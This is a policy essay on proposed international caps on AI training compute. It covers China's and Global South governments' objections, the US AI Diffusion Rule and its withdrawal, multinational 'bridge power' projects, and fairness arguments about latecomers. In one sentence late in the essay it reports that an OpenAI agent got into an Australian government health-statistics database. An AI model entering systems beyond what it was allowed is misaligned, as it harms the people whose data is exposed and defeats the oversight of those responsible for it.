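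In the initiative, China also calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in AI development and governance. A uniform cap would be an equal rule, but it might not give equal opportunities if one country had ten times the chips when the cap began. China wrote the initiative to oppose restrictions on only some countries, so it does not settle which principle should take priority under a limit that applies to everyone.

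China's 2025 action plan, published by Digital Watch as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calls for faster construction of computing power and data centres around the world, common standards for computing power, and support for countries, "especially the Global South", to develop AI suited to their own conditions. These goals do not rule out a ceiling on the very largest training runs, which hardly any developing country could reach, but they would be much harder to reconcile with a frozen total compute allowance.

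Xi repeated the theme in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi 2026). He warned of "new historical injustices" and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", the German broadcaster DW reports. The speech also contained China's usual objection to the "overstretching" of national security, according to Fortune (2026). That objection is about export controls. Xi also asked countries to strengthen their awareness of risk and keep AI "secure and controllable", so China's official position leaves room for safety rules.

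The day before the speech, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. They included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, 2026). Lin Jian, a spokesperson for the ministry, described the organisation as China's answer to the call of the Global South and said it would help countries coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. China also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, centres for applying AI, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. These offers could be useful, but they include no stated quantity of chips or computing power.

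The organisation gives China a forum to present its complaint as one that poorer countries share. To some extent they do, since they also depend on foreign chips. But China is far ahead of most of them, and it has faced a similar charge itself. In September a reporter asked about claims that China was "pulling up the ladder" on other Global South countries, referring to economic development in general rather than AI. Mao Ning replied that China "never pulls up the ladder from any country", according to the foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*.

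Neither these documents nor the September replies propose or reject a verified compute cap that would bind both China and the United States, so they don't prove that China has refused one.

### The American chips that China avoided

If China's complaint were simply that it cannot buy enough American chips, it should welcome every chip that Washington lets through. It has not.

In July 2025 the United States said it would again allow Nvidia to sell China the H20, a chip it had weakened to comply with the export controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that China was not getting America's best, second-best or even third-best products, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for exported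 chips to have tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and the *Financial Times* reported that Lutnick's remarks had insulted senior officials. In August, the authorities also asked publicly owned computing hubs to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers, according to Brussels Report.

In December 2025, Trump announced that the United States would license sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Jake Sullivan was appalled, and Brookings quoted him as saying that China's leaders "can't believe their luck". But by the spring of 2026, Lutnick was indicating that none had been shipped, according to the news report *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*. Washington had attached conditions to the sales, so Chinese reluctance may not have been the only cause.

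Beijing had at least three reasons to be wary. It feared that the chips might let Americans track or disable Chinese computers. It wanted Chinese chipmakers to have customers, because they can't improve without sales. And it did not want to rely on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. Chinese companies may well weigh these concerns differently. The large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips suggests that many would buy whatever they could get.

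Suppose a treaty capped China at five million H100-equivalents, far above what it has now, but China could fill most of that allowance only with American chips. Washington could shrink the allowance in practice at any time by withholding export licences, and buying the chips would take sales away from Huawei. China would probably value the allowance more if it could fill it with domestic chips, or if the treaty guaranteed deliveries even during a political dispute.

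Enforcement is a further obstacle. A cap would be easier to verify if chips reported their location or could not be connected to an oversized cluster, but the Chinese regulator treated similar functions as a threat in 2025. If only American companies designed these chips, China would have to trust its rival not to use them for spying or sabotage. Chips made in China would avoid that problem, but Americans would then need some way to check the output of Chinese factories. A cap that China could accept might therefore need monitoring hardware that both sides can inspect, as well as inspectors at factories in both countries.

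### What China might accept

Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about pacing, but not rejection, among Chinese technology and policy specialists. Many doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan could work. But some influential members of China's AI policy community said in private that they were increasingly worried about the dangers of the most advanced systems and interested in pacing as one response. Their interest is a reason to try negotiations, but they advise on policy and do not necessarily decide it, so we can't predict from it how negotiations would end.

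The closest thing to an official demand for equal limits came two weeks before Amodei's essay, when Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, set conditions for talks. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that, before any substantive discussion, the United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Countries would also have to agree on the line between real security threats and technological competition. The post accused Washington of trying to "make China accept an order partly defined by American companies".

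This was a demand about safety rules, not compute, and it came from an account that often signals official thinking, not from a ministry. It is still a more useful guide to a possible cap than the replies to Amodei. An agreement that required the same audits in both countries, under rules both had helped write, would meet the stated conditions. It would also put foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, and the post contained no offer to allow that.

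Access to advanced models is another likely condition. Bloomberg reports that Chinese officials worry about hostile uses of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at hacking, and question why Anthropic won't let China use it for ordinary purposes. A cap that allowed existing models like Mythos but barred China from training an equivalent would prolong that worry. China might want either access to Mythos or a starting level high enough to build an equivalent.

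China's commerce ministry was open to talks even in its angriest statement. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" based on equality and mutual benefit, while threatening countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. The two governments have since arranged a hotline for AI incidents, which requires neither to give up any compute.

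### Fairness and advantage

China would gain from nearly everything it calls fair. Open access to American models would help its companies learn from them, and an end to the chip controls would remove its biggest handicap. Its own export controls also suggest that it does not oppose unilateral restrictions as such. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals whose refining it dominates, then suspended them for a year after talks with Washington. China described those controls as legitimate protection of its security, and the United States describes its chip controls the same way.

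This is evidence about what China wants, but it doesn't make the complaint wrong. The table above would be just as true if someone with no stake in the dispute had made it. By the same standard, Anthropic may profit from a slowdown that the world also needs, so Xiao did not refute Amodei by pointing to Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nor did Liu Shaoshan, another researcher quoted by the Global Times, refute him by pointing out that warnings about AI can raise an AI company's value.

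Motive matters more for predicting how a government will behave under an agreement. A country that mainly wants equal treatment should be content with a cap that lets it catch up. One that wants to lead would also accept the cap at first, but might try to leave once it had caught up. The United States would also be tempted to leave when its lead began to shrink. Neither side can prove its good intentions in advance, so each would need ways to check the other's compute and some assurance that the other could not win quickly by leaving.

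One test of China's sincerity would be its attitude to countries further behind. If each country's total allowance were based on the chips it already has, China would be held to a fraction of the American level, and by its own principles it would be right to object. But Indonesia and Pakistan, two founding members of its new organisation, would be held far below China. China's appeal to equal rights would be much easier to believe if it supported larger allowances for all countries that are behind, including some that might one day compete with it. If it sought a larger allowance only for itself, the appeal would look like a bargaining position.

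## What happened when the United States capped chips country by country?

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule capping the advanced AI chips that most countries could buy. The AI Diffusion Rule, officially the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. It is the closest any government has come to writing national compute allowances into law. The next administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. But governments and companies had four months to object, and their objections suggest what middle powers might dislike about a global system of allowances.

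### Favoured, limited and blocked

The rule had three tiers. The top tier consisted of 18 partners: Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten of the European Union's 27 members. Companies based there could generally buy as many chips as they wanted. The bottom tier consisted of China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, which could expect to be refused. All other countries were in the middle tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same tier as Yemen.

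The bureau favoured countries that met two criteria. Their governments had to have measures that prevented chips from being diverted to places like China, and their companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its allies.

For each country in the middle tier, the ceiling was 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of chip speed on which an H100 scores about 15,800. That is about 50,000 H100s to cover the three years from 2025 to 2027. Buyers had several ways to get more:

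| Route for a buyer in the middle tier | Limit in the rule | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, for the whole country | 790 million TPP to the end of 2027 | 50,000 |
| The same, after government assurances | Up to 1,580 million TPP | Up to 100,000 |
| Approved national company, per country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

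A government could get the larger ceiling if it promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests and Washington judged the promise good enough. A company seeking approved status had to meet strict security standards, satisfy four US government departments and show that it was reducing its reliance on Chinese suppliers.

The ceiling was much looser than it looked because small orders and approved companies' chips did not count towards it. A country with three approved companies could have had almost a million extra H100s by 2027. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) points out that a buyer could also have set up several shell organisations and placed a small order through each.

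Once approved, companies from the favoured countries could put up to 25% of their AI computing power outside the top tier, with no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Google, which had about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could have installed 350,000 in a single middle-tier country, seven times that country's own cap. The rule would have let such a country host more compute than its cap allowed, as long as a foreign company owned the excess.

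### How far behind?

The bureau set the limits for approved companies about "12 months, or one generation" behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would need. This was about right by the arithmetic used earlier. An approved company at its limit in late 2026, with 270,000 H100s, could have finished a training run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the largest of that year, in under four months.

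The ordinary ceiling was much tighter. A country that put all 50,000 H100s into one project could have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in 58 days, a respectable amount of compute for early 2025. But a run of 10^27 FLOP would have taken 19 months, and the ceiling was not due to rise until after 2027.

CSIS calculates that a ceiling of 50,000 H100s' worth of performance would allow about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips, which would do the same amount of work as the 50,000 H100s. Countries in the middle tier would have fallen behind because the leaders' training runs kept growing while the ceiling stayed fixed.

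The ceiling also did not vary with population, so it came to about one H100 for every 27 people in Estonia and one for every 29,000 in India. The Carnegie Endowment thought that 50,000 chips would cover much commercial use in most countries, but that India would reach the limit quickly and should have a higher one.

### Who objected, and to what

The European Commission objected the day the administration announced the rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* expressed concern about restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". It said that letting the EU buy advanced chips "without limitations" was in America's own interest, and called Europe an economic opportunity rather than a security risk.

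Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all in the middle tier, objected to their exclusion from the favoured list. Their foreign ministers warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and damage to their national AI industries (Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*). DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a European technology trade association, complained that the rule treated some EU members and NATO allies worse than others.

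The complaint about the single market was justified. A German company could buy chips freely once it certified that it would not pass them on to a company from outside the top tier without American permission. Selling them to a Lithuanian company, normally no harder than selling them to another German one, would therefore have needed US approval.

India and Israel also complained about being left out of the favoured group, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie noted that the rule contained no guidance on how a country could move up, and thought a clearer path would reduce the perception that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently.

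Malaysia probably had the most investment to lose. CSIS expected it to be the hardest-hit country, because its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. Nearly half of that capacity was for advanced Nvidia chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that share could have powered very roughly 1.2 million of them, more than 20 times the national ceiling. Approved companies could have supplied some of the chips, but Oracle, an American cloud company with $6.5 billion of planned investment in Malaysia, was likely to exceed the 7% limit. But Washington wanted to stop some of the threatened investment, such as the 628 megawatts that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, expected to lease in Malaysia by 2027.

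The Gulf states had mixed interests. Saudi Arabia's and the United Arab Emirates' AI ambitions depended on getting more compute. But some countries in the region had previously needed a licence for every advanced chip, and the rule gave them ways to buy some without one. CSIS thought the Emirates would welcome the added clarity and had a good chance of getting its companies approved.

Chip and cloud companies objected too. Nvidia spoke out against the rule, according to Kharon, a firm that researches trade risks. An Oracle executive published a series of blog posts against it. Both companies stood to lose business.

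The Commission wanted unlimited purchases for the whole EU, and the Baltic states, India and Israel wanted a place in the top tier. None of these complaints was about a shared limit on AI. Ranking countries by the risk of diversion makes some sense, since smugglers move a lot of chips through third countries. But the Baltic states were reliable American allies, and the United States alone had chosen and applied the criteria, and had published no way to appeal.

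CSIS identifies another grievance, which applies even to countries that would never have reached their cap. It argues that telling a country it was never going to win is different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". I expect this difference would matter less to a government that had helped write the rule.

### Withdrawal, and what came next

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule and issued new guidance on overseas AI chips, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Kharon quotes the department as saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

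Those reasons are similar to what companies and allies had said, but that doesn't prove their objections ended the rule. A new president had taken office, American companies wanted foreign customers, and some officials were reportedly interested in using chips to bargain with countries one at a time. The rule also remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months.

Bargaining worked reasonably well for the EU at first. Its August 2025 trade deal covered $40 billion of American AI chips, and in return the EU agreed to security standards against "technology leakage to destinations of concern" (Bermingham, 2025, *EU to curb AI chip flows to China*). The deal was with the whole EU, not just the ten favoured members.

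Ten months later, Europeans lost access to two of the best American models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) describes the order as a ban on use by foreign nationals, which forced Anthropic to cut off all users outside the United States. Virkkunen again replied that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. France and Germany lost access even though they had been in the top tier in 2025.

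In November 2026, the bureau formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule and added new restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists two that matter here:

- Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States.
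- Exporters anywhere need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s' worth.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computers abroad, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a Singapore company, Megaspeed, that is suspected of selling such access.

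This may be worse for a Malaysian company than the rule it replaced. The old ceiling came with a presumption that Washington would approve orders until the country reached it, so a company could plan around a known limit, which it can't do with a licence requirement alone. The exemption also gives American companies an advantage over Malaysian ones in Malaysia.

### Building a third option

Seven months before the order to Anthropic, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) predicted this kind of trouble. The paper, published by an AI governance group at Oxford, is about "bridge powers", which are countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. It argues that they must either rely on American or Chinese AI, which the supplier can withdraw, degrade or raise the price of, or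 avoid it and fall behind economically and militarily.

Their solution is to build frontier models together, as European countries built Airbus. Training a model costs the same however many countries share it, although running it costs more as more people use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster for it $20.6 billion, which is too much for almost any bridge power alone but affordable for a group. Europe also plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

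The plan has some weak points. Its cost estimates could easily be too low, and according to the paper, Amodei expected runs costing $5–10 billion as early as 2026. By the paper's count, 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who left home decades ago and may not want to return. Most importantly, the project would need American chips, according to the paper's own notes. It could end its members' dependence on foreign models, but Washington could still refuse to sell them the hardware.

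The Diffusion Rule would have been a serious obstacle to a partnership between, for example, France, Germany, Poland and India. It required a German data centre that bought chips without a licence to promise not to rent Polish or Indian companies enough computing power to train a closed model above 10^26 FLOP, unless the US government agreed. The rule also restricted exports of such a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, even if the partners had trained it in Europe on American chips. They could have avoided that restriction by publishing the weights, which would have made the model available to everyone.

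### What would a global cap do to the project?

A per-run cap at 10^27 FLOP would help it a lot. Half a million chips as fast as H100s, about what the five gigafactories should have, could complete a run that size in 58 days. Without a cap, the largest runs would reach 2.5 x 10^28 FLOP if they grew fivefold a year for two more years, and the same chips would need four years to complete one. The cap would keep the largest runs from growing while the partners built their data centres.

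A cap at 10^24 would remove the reason to pool compute for training. Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, could probably reach that limit in just over a day. The partners could still share researchers and data, but they could not build the frontier model they wanted.

A speed cap could stop the gigafactories themselves. One with 100,000 H100s would have ten times the lower limit proposed for a data centre and would be at the higher one. Abecassis and colleagues suggest spreading some of the training across sites in several countries, which might get round a limit on each building. Negotiators could prevent that by counting linked sites together, as the American rule of November 2026 does for remote access.

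Freezing each country's total compute allowance would be the worst outcome. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents and the United States had 1,079,000, according to the paper, whose dataset covers only part of the world's compute. A freeze at that point would have kept the ratio at about 14 to one and prevented Europe from building any of the gigafactories.

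### Why middle powers might want a cap anyway

Middle powers could be harmed by an AI disaster that began in California or Beijing, but they have little say over how fast developers there move. A cap that bound both superpowers would reduce that danger. It would also limit what Abecassis and colleagues call weakness, because the leaders could no longer extend their lead through ever larger training runs. Countries that were never going to train a 10^28 FLOP model would give up very little by agreeing to the cap.

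Dependency is harder to fix, because under a per-run cap the United States would keep most of the world's chips and could still cut off a customer. But if several countries had models of similar quality, losing access to one supplier would hurt less. Middle powers would therefore benefit only if they could reach the cap and it limited the leaders. The Diffusion Rule did not meet the second condition, since it restrained almost everyone except the United States and its closest partners.

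Middle powers could also lead the negotiations, because both superpowers want advanced chips and chipmaking machines from firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that if Washington shut its allies out, Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to help with further controls on chipmaking equipment or drop existing ones. Carnegie was discussing export controls, but the same countries could in principle make their supplies conditional on a shared cap.

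Doing so would be risky. Washington claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, and the November 2026 rule keeps that claim in force worldwide for advanced chips. Taiwan and South Korea also rely on the United States for defence. It would be easier for these countries to propose a cap together and offer to help verify it than to force one on either superpower.

A successful bridge-power project would strengthen their position. Abecassis and colleagues expect frontier models to provide useful leverage in talks about AI, and want the project to make responsible development one of its main goals. But the project would also add another competitor at the frontier, and the partners might be less willing to support a strict cap after spending tens of billions of dollars to get there.

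## What do Global South governments and campaigners object to?

Developing countries rarely objected to compute caps in their many statements about AI in 2026. Most complained that they had too little access to AI and too little influence over it, and some complained about premature regulation. Pakistan came closest to discussing caps when it warned that a slowdown could shut other countries out.

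Global South governments and campaigners had several chances to speak. In July, 163 countries sent delegations to Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The World AI Conference in Shanghai followed that month. In September, 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in New York mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

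### Four complaints

The simplest complaint is that these countries lack compute. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered in Geneva for a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and listed computing capacity among the gaps that international cooperation should close. Jahangir and Hendrix report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026) that Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer and affordable access in September.

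The gap is large, though data centre counts are a poor measure of it. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, lists about 260 data centres in Africa and 4,438 in the United States. But it lists only 369 in China, fewer than in Germany or Britain, which suggests that the number of buildings is a bad guide to AI compute. Private investment is a better guide to the gap. It came to $344.7 billion for AI in 2025, and only about $40 billion of that went to countries other than the United States, China and Britain. This shortage would exist with or without a compute cap.

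Another complaint is that developing countries have no voice in the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for a part in setting "safety approaches" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). A compute cap is a safety approach, so this complaint would apply to it even in a country that could never reach the limit.

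A seat at the UN might not give developing countries much say over a compute cap. Cai and Guan observe that these countries have the most influence in bodies such as the General Assembly, whose AI resolutions are not binding, and the least in the smaller groups that settle technical standards and export controls. A compute cap would have to be binding, and the countries with the chips might well agree on it among themselves. Schoemaker (2026), who works at the UN's university, points out in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that these smaller groups choose their own members, so a country with little to trade has to join on terms set by others. Schoemaker calls the result "dependency with better access".

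The third complaint is about relying on foreign systems. A RAND analysis cited by Third World Network found that American chatbots received about 93% of visits to the major chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6%. Open models reduce this dependence somewhat, but Cai and Guan warn that even a model that is free to download costs money to use, because running it takes chips and engineers.

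Campaigners put this more angrily. Three days before the Geneva meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, issued a joint statement about the "neocolonial structures of development". They complained that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while the South supplies minerals, energy and badly treated labour, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). China, whose companies were among those criticised, put its name to the G77's complaints a few days later. In the full text, also published by CIPESA (2026), an African member of the alliance, the campaigners demand a global public computing facility. They also invoke "common but differentiated responsibilities",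 the principle in climate treaties that all countries share a duty but some must do more. They use it to ask for investment in the South, not for larger compute allowances.

The complaint most relevant to a cap is that rules made now could block later development. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said in Shanghai, "Governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, 2026). Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia."

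Enkhbayar objected to early regulation, and Shettima to policy driven by fear of AI. President Javier Milei of Argentina also opposed early regulation, but mainly because he distrusts governments with power over what people create. That objection has little to do with being behind, and would apply equally in a place that leads in AI, such as California.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, did talk about limits on speed. He told the Security Council that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", a day after the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for "responsible pacing" (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports his argument that if a few countries or companies set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing divides would get worse and a safety agenda could become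 a way of excluding people from technology. Nine days earlier, China had objected to much the same combination of a few setting the pace and restrictions holding others back. Dar did not reject a limit that would bind everyone.

### Would a cap bind these countries?

Hardly any developing country could approach a per-run cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP soon, since the chips alone would cost about $900 million for the lower cap and $9 billion for the higher. Cai and Guan grade countries' AI capability but leave out a "high" grade, because virtually no country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China in all areas. But a national centre with 1,000 modern chips could reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

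A cap that binds nobody in the Global South today can still close an option for later. Suppose a country can now manage a training run of 10^23 FLOP, which would take 100 H100s about a month. The time it would need to reach each limit depends on how fast its compute grows:

| Per-run cap | If its compute grows fivefold a year | If its compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 years | 3.3 years |
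| 10^26 FLOP | 4.3 years | 10 years |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5.7 years | 13 years |

Few developing countries could match the frontier's fivefold growth, so the last column is probably more realistic. A government might reasonably not care about a limit it wouldn't reach until 2039.

The country should care more if the cap can fall. If the limit starts at 10^27 FLOP and falls to a third of its level each year while the country's compute doubles each year, the two meet after about five years, at 3.5 x 10^24 FLOP. An agreement that seemed irrelevant to the country when it signed would then hold it to a limit close to the strictest that anyone now proposes. This might be less bad than it sounds, because with up-to-date algorithms the country's model could still match a 10^27 FLOP model of today. The country, like everyone else, would have lost the chance to go further.

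Most of what developing countries do with AI now would remain legal. Cai and Guan consider it more practical for these countries to build on foreign models, or adapt open ones with local data, than to make everything themselves. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations (FLOP) per parameter (a learned number in the model) per token (a word or part of one). Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens of Swahili would therefore take about 4 x 10^21 FLOP, or 4% of the 10^23 limit on further training that Scher and colleagues propose.

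Licensing could affect these countries much sooner than the ceiling itself. Scher and colleagues propose oversight of new training runs starting at 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100s could reach in a month. A university in Accra or Dhaka might have to deal with foreign inspectors decades before its country could train a frontier model. In a complaint close to Enkhbayar's, Cai and Guan warn that adopting expensive compliance rules too early may leave countries with little capacity less room to innovate.

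For many of these governments, the important questions are who sets the limit and who may change it. A country that could accept a limit of 10^27 would have good reason to worry if a panel of foreign experts could lower it to 10^24 without the country's consent.

### India and Fiji

"The Global South" includes countries that would want very different things from a negotiation. Cai and Guan divide it into four types, based on what each country is able to do and what it wants AI policy to achieve. The last column below applies their types to caps:

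| Type | Examples | Main aim | The cap that would matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda | AI for farming, health and schools | A small total allowance, which would limit the use of finished models |
| Rule-balancing | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore | Flexible regional rules | An allowance that counts foreign-owned data centres |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Their own computing centres, models and standards | A low per-run cap or speed cap |
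| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean states | Ready-made rules from UNESCO or regional bodies | Probably none |

India could make good use of permission for one very large training run, but Fiji would gain little from it and much more from reliable access to somebody else's model. If negotiators gave every developing country a larger compute allowance, a handful would probably use nearly all of the increase.

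Some of the stronger countries are also becoming suppliers. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) reports that China, India and the Gulf states are all offering more AI technology to poorer countries. That gives buyers more choice, but an island state that switched from an American model to an Indian one would still depend on a foreign system. Its government might not see why India's right to build large models should take priority over the island's protection from them.

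Cai and Guan expect these countries to form loose coalitions on particular issues, such as affordable computing power and data in local languages, rather than act as a single bloc. Their report was written in China for a Chinese conference, which is a reason to be somewhat skeptical of its praise for Beijing's initiatives. Its finding that the Global South is divided is more credible, because China prefers to present these countries' complaints as shared. The report's country types are rough, though. For example, Barbados belongs to the group that mostly takes its rules from others, but its prime minister made one of the clearest demands to help write them.

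### Why poorer countries might want a ceiling

A country can suffer from AI that it had no part in building. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Poorer countries have the same reason as middle powers to want a cap on the leading companies, and they often have fewer experts to handle such an accident. In the speech where he warned about gatekeeping, Dar also said, "The risks of uncontrolled AI would be borne by all".

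Poorer countries would also give up fairly little, at least in their own projects. According to Cai and Guan, these countries' most pressing needs include early warnings for farmers, public health, education and digital identity. Existing models can help with much of that. The World Bank has said that AI could bring developing countries a century of development in a decade, but only if they deal with shortages of electricity, connectivity and skills. A cap on the largest training runs would not worsen those shortages.

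A compute cap could harm even countries where no company has to cancel a training run. If more powerful AI would have produced a cheap malaria vaccine, a farmer in Congo could lose more from the cap than an office worker in San Francisco. The size of the loss depends on how much existing models can still achieve and on whether the benefits of better ones would have reached poor countries. It is far from certain that they would have, since only about 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in rich ones.

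Several governments and campaigners from the Global South favour some kind of limits on AI. Dar warned about gatekeeping but also wanted humans to stay in control of "limiting the speed and nature" of AI's future capabilities, in Geo News' paraphrase. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, told the UN, "We must not allow the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The two campaigning networks called for the precautionary principle and for a global moratorium on the sale and use of AI that poses a high risk to human rights, such as spyware, social scoring and autonomous weapons.

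None of them named a limit on compute. The campaigners' moratorium would limit uses, so it would ban a small spyware system but allow an enormous model that did nothing on their list. Liberia wanted action but didn't specify a mechanism. Dar came closest to supporting a cap, on the condition that decisions be made in open UN forums where every country could take part. The United States rejected that at the same meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, invited allies and partners to "share in the benefits" of AI but opposed any new global body to constrain it. His offer might give some countries better access to American AI, but no say over how fast the United States develops it.

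## Is it unfair to hold latecomers to the same limit?

An equal limit can be unfair to countries that are behind, but it doesn't follow that they should get a higher limit on training runs. The fairness objection to an equal cap goes roughly like this:

1. The incumbents gained from a period in which nobody limited compute.
2. An equal limit would let them keep that gain and would stop followers from making it.
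3. The followers did not cause the danger that the limit is meant to prevent.
4. A rule is unfair if it makes countries that did not cause a danger give up a gain that others keep.

So an equal limit is unfair to followers.

No government quoted so far has made the argument in this form, but China, Pakistan and others would need a similar one if the leading countries proposed an equal cap.

### The leaders' head start

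Critics of trade rules have long made a similar argument. *Kicking Away the Ladder* (Chang, 2002) argues that today's rich countries developed with the help of tariffs and export subsidies, which they now urge poor countries to avoid. Britain and the United States relied on them especially heavily. The title comes from Friedrich List, a nineteenth-century German economist, who said Britain had climbed to the top and was kicking away the ladder by preaching free trade to everyone else. List thought free trade suited the country that had already built its factories, even though the rule was the same for all.

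In a review of *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Irwin (2004) replies that high tariffs and strong growth can occur together without one causing the other. He adds that Chang looked only at countries that succeeded, not at those that tried the same policies and failed. He also argues that trade agreements leave poor countries freer than Chang suggests.

Part of this reply is weak for AI. Every frontier model has taken an enormous amount of compute to train, so the incumbents' models clearly depended on having no strict limit. But it is much less clear that a country must train such a model to become rich. Irwin cites research showing that the United States overtook Britain in income per person largely through more productive services, not manufacturing. A country might likewise gain more from using AI well in its offices and hospitals than from building it.

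The leading countries' AI could also make it harder for poorer countries to develop. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* warns that AI able to do remote office work might cost much less than workers in developing countries, which would remove several early stages of export-led growth. A cap low enough to delay such AI would give those countries more time to grow through exports, though it would also stop them from building their own.

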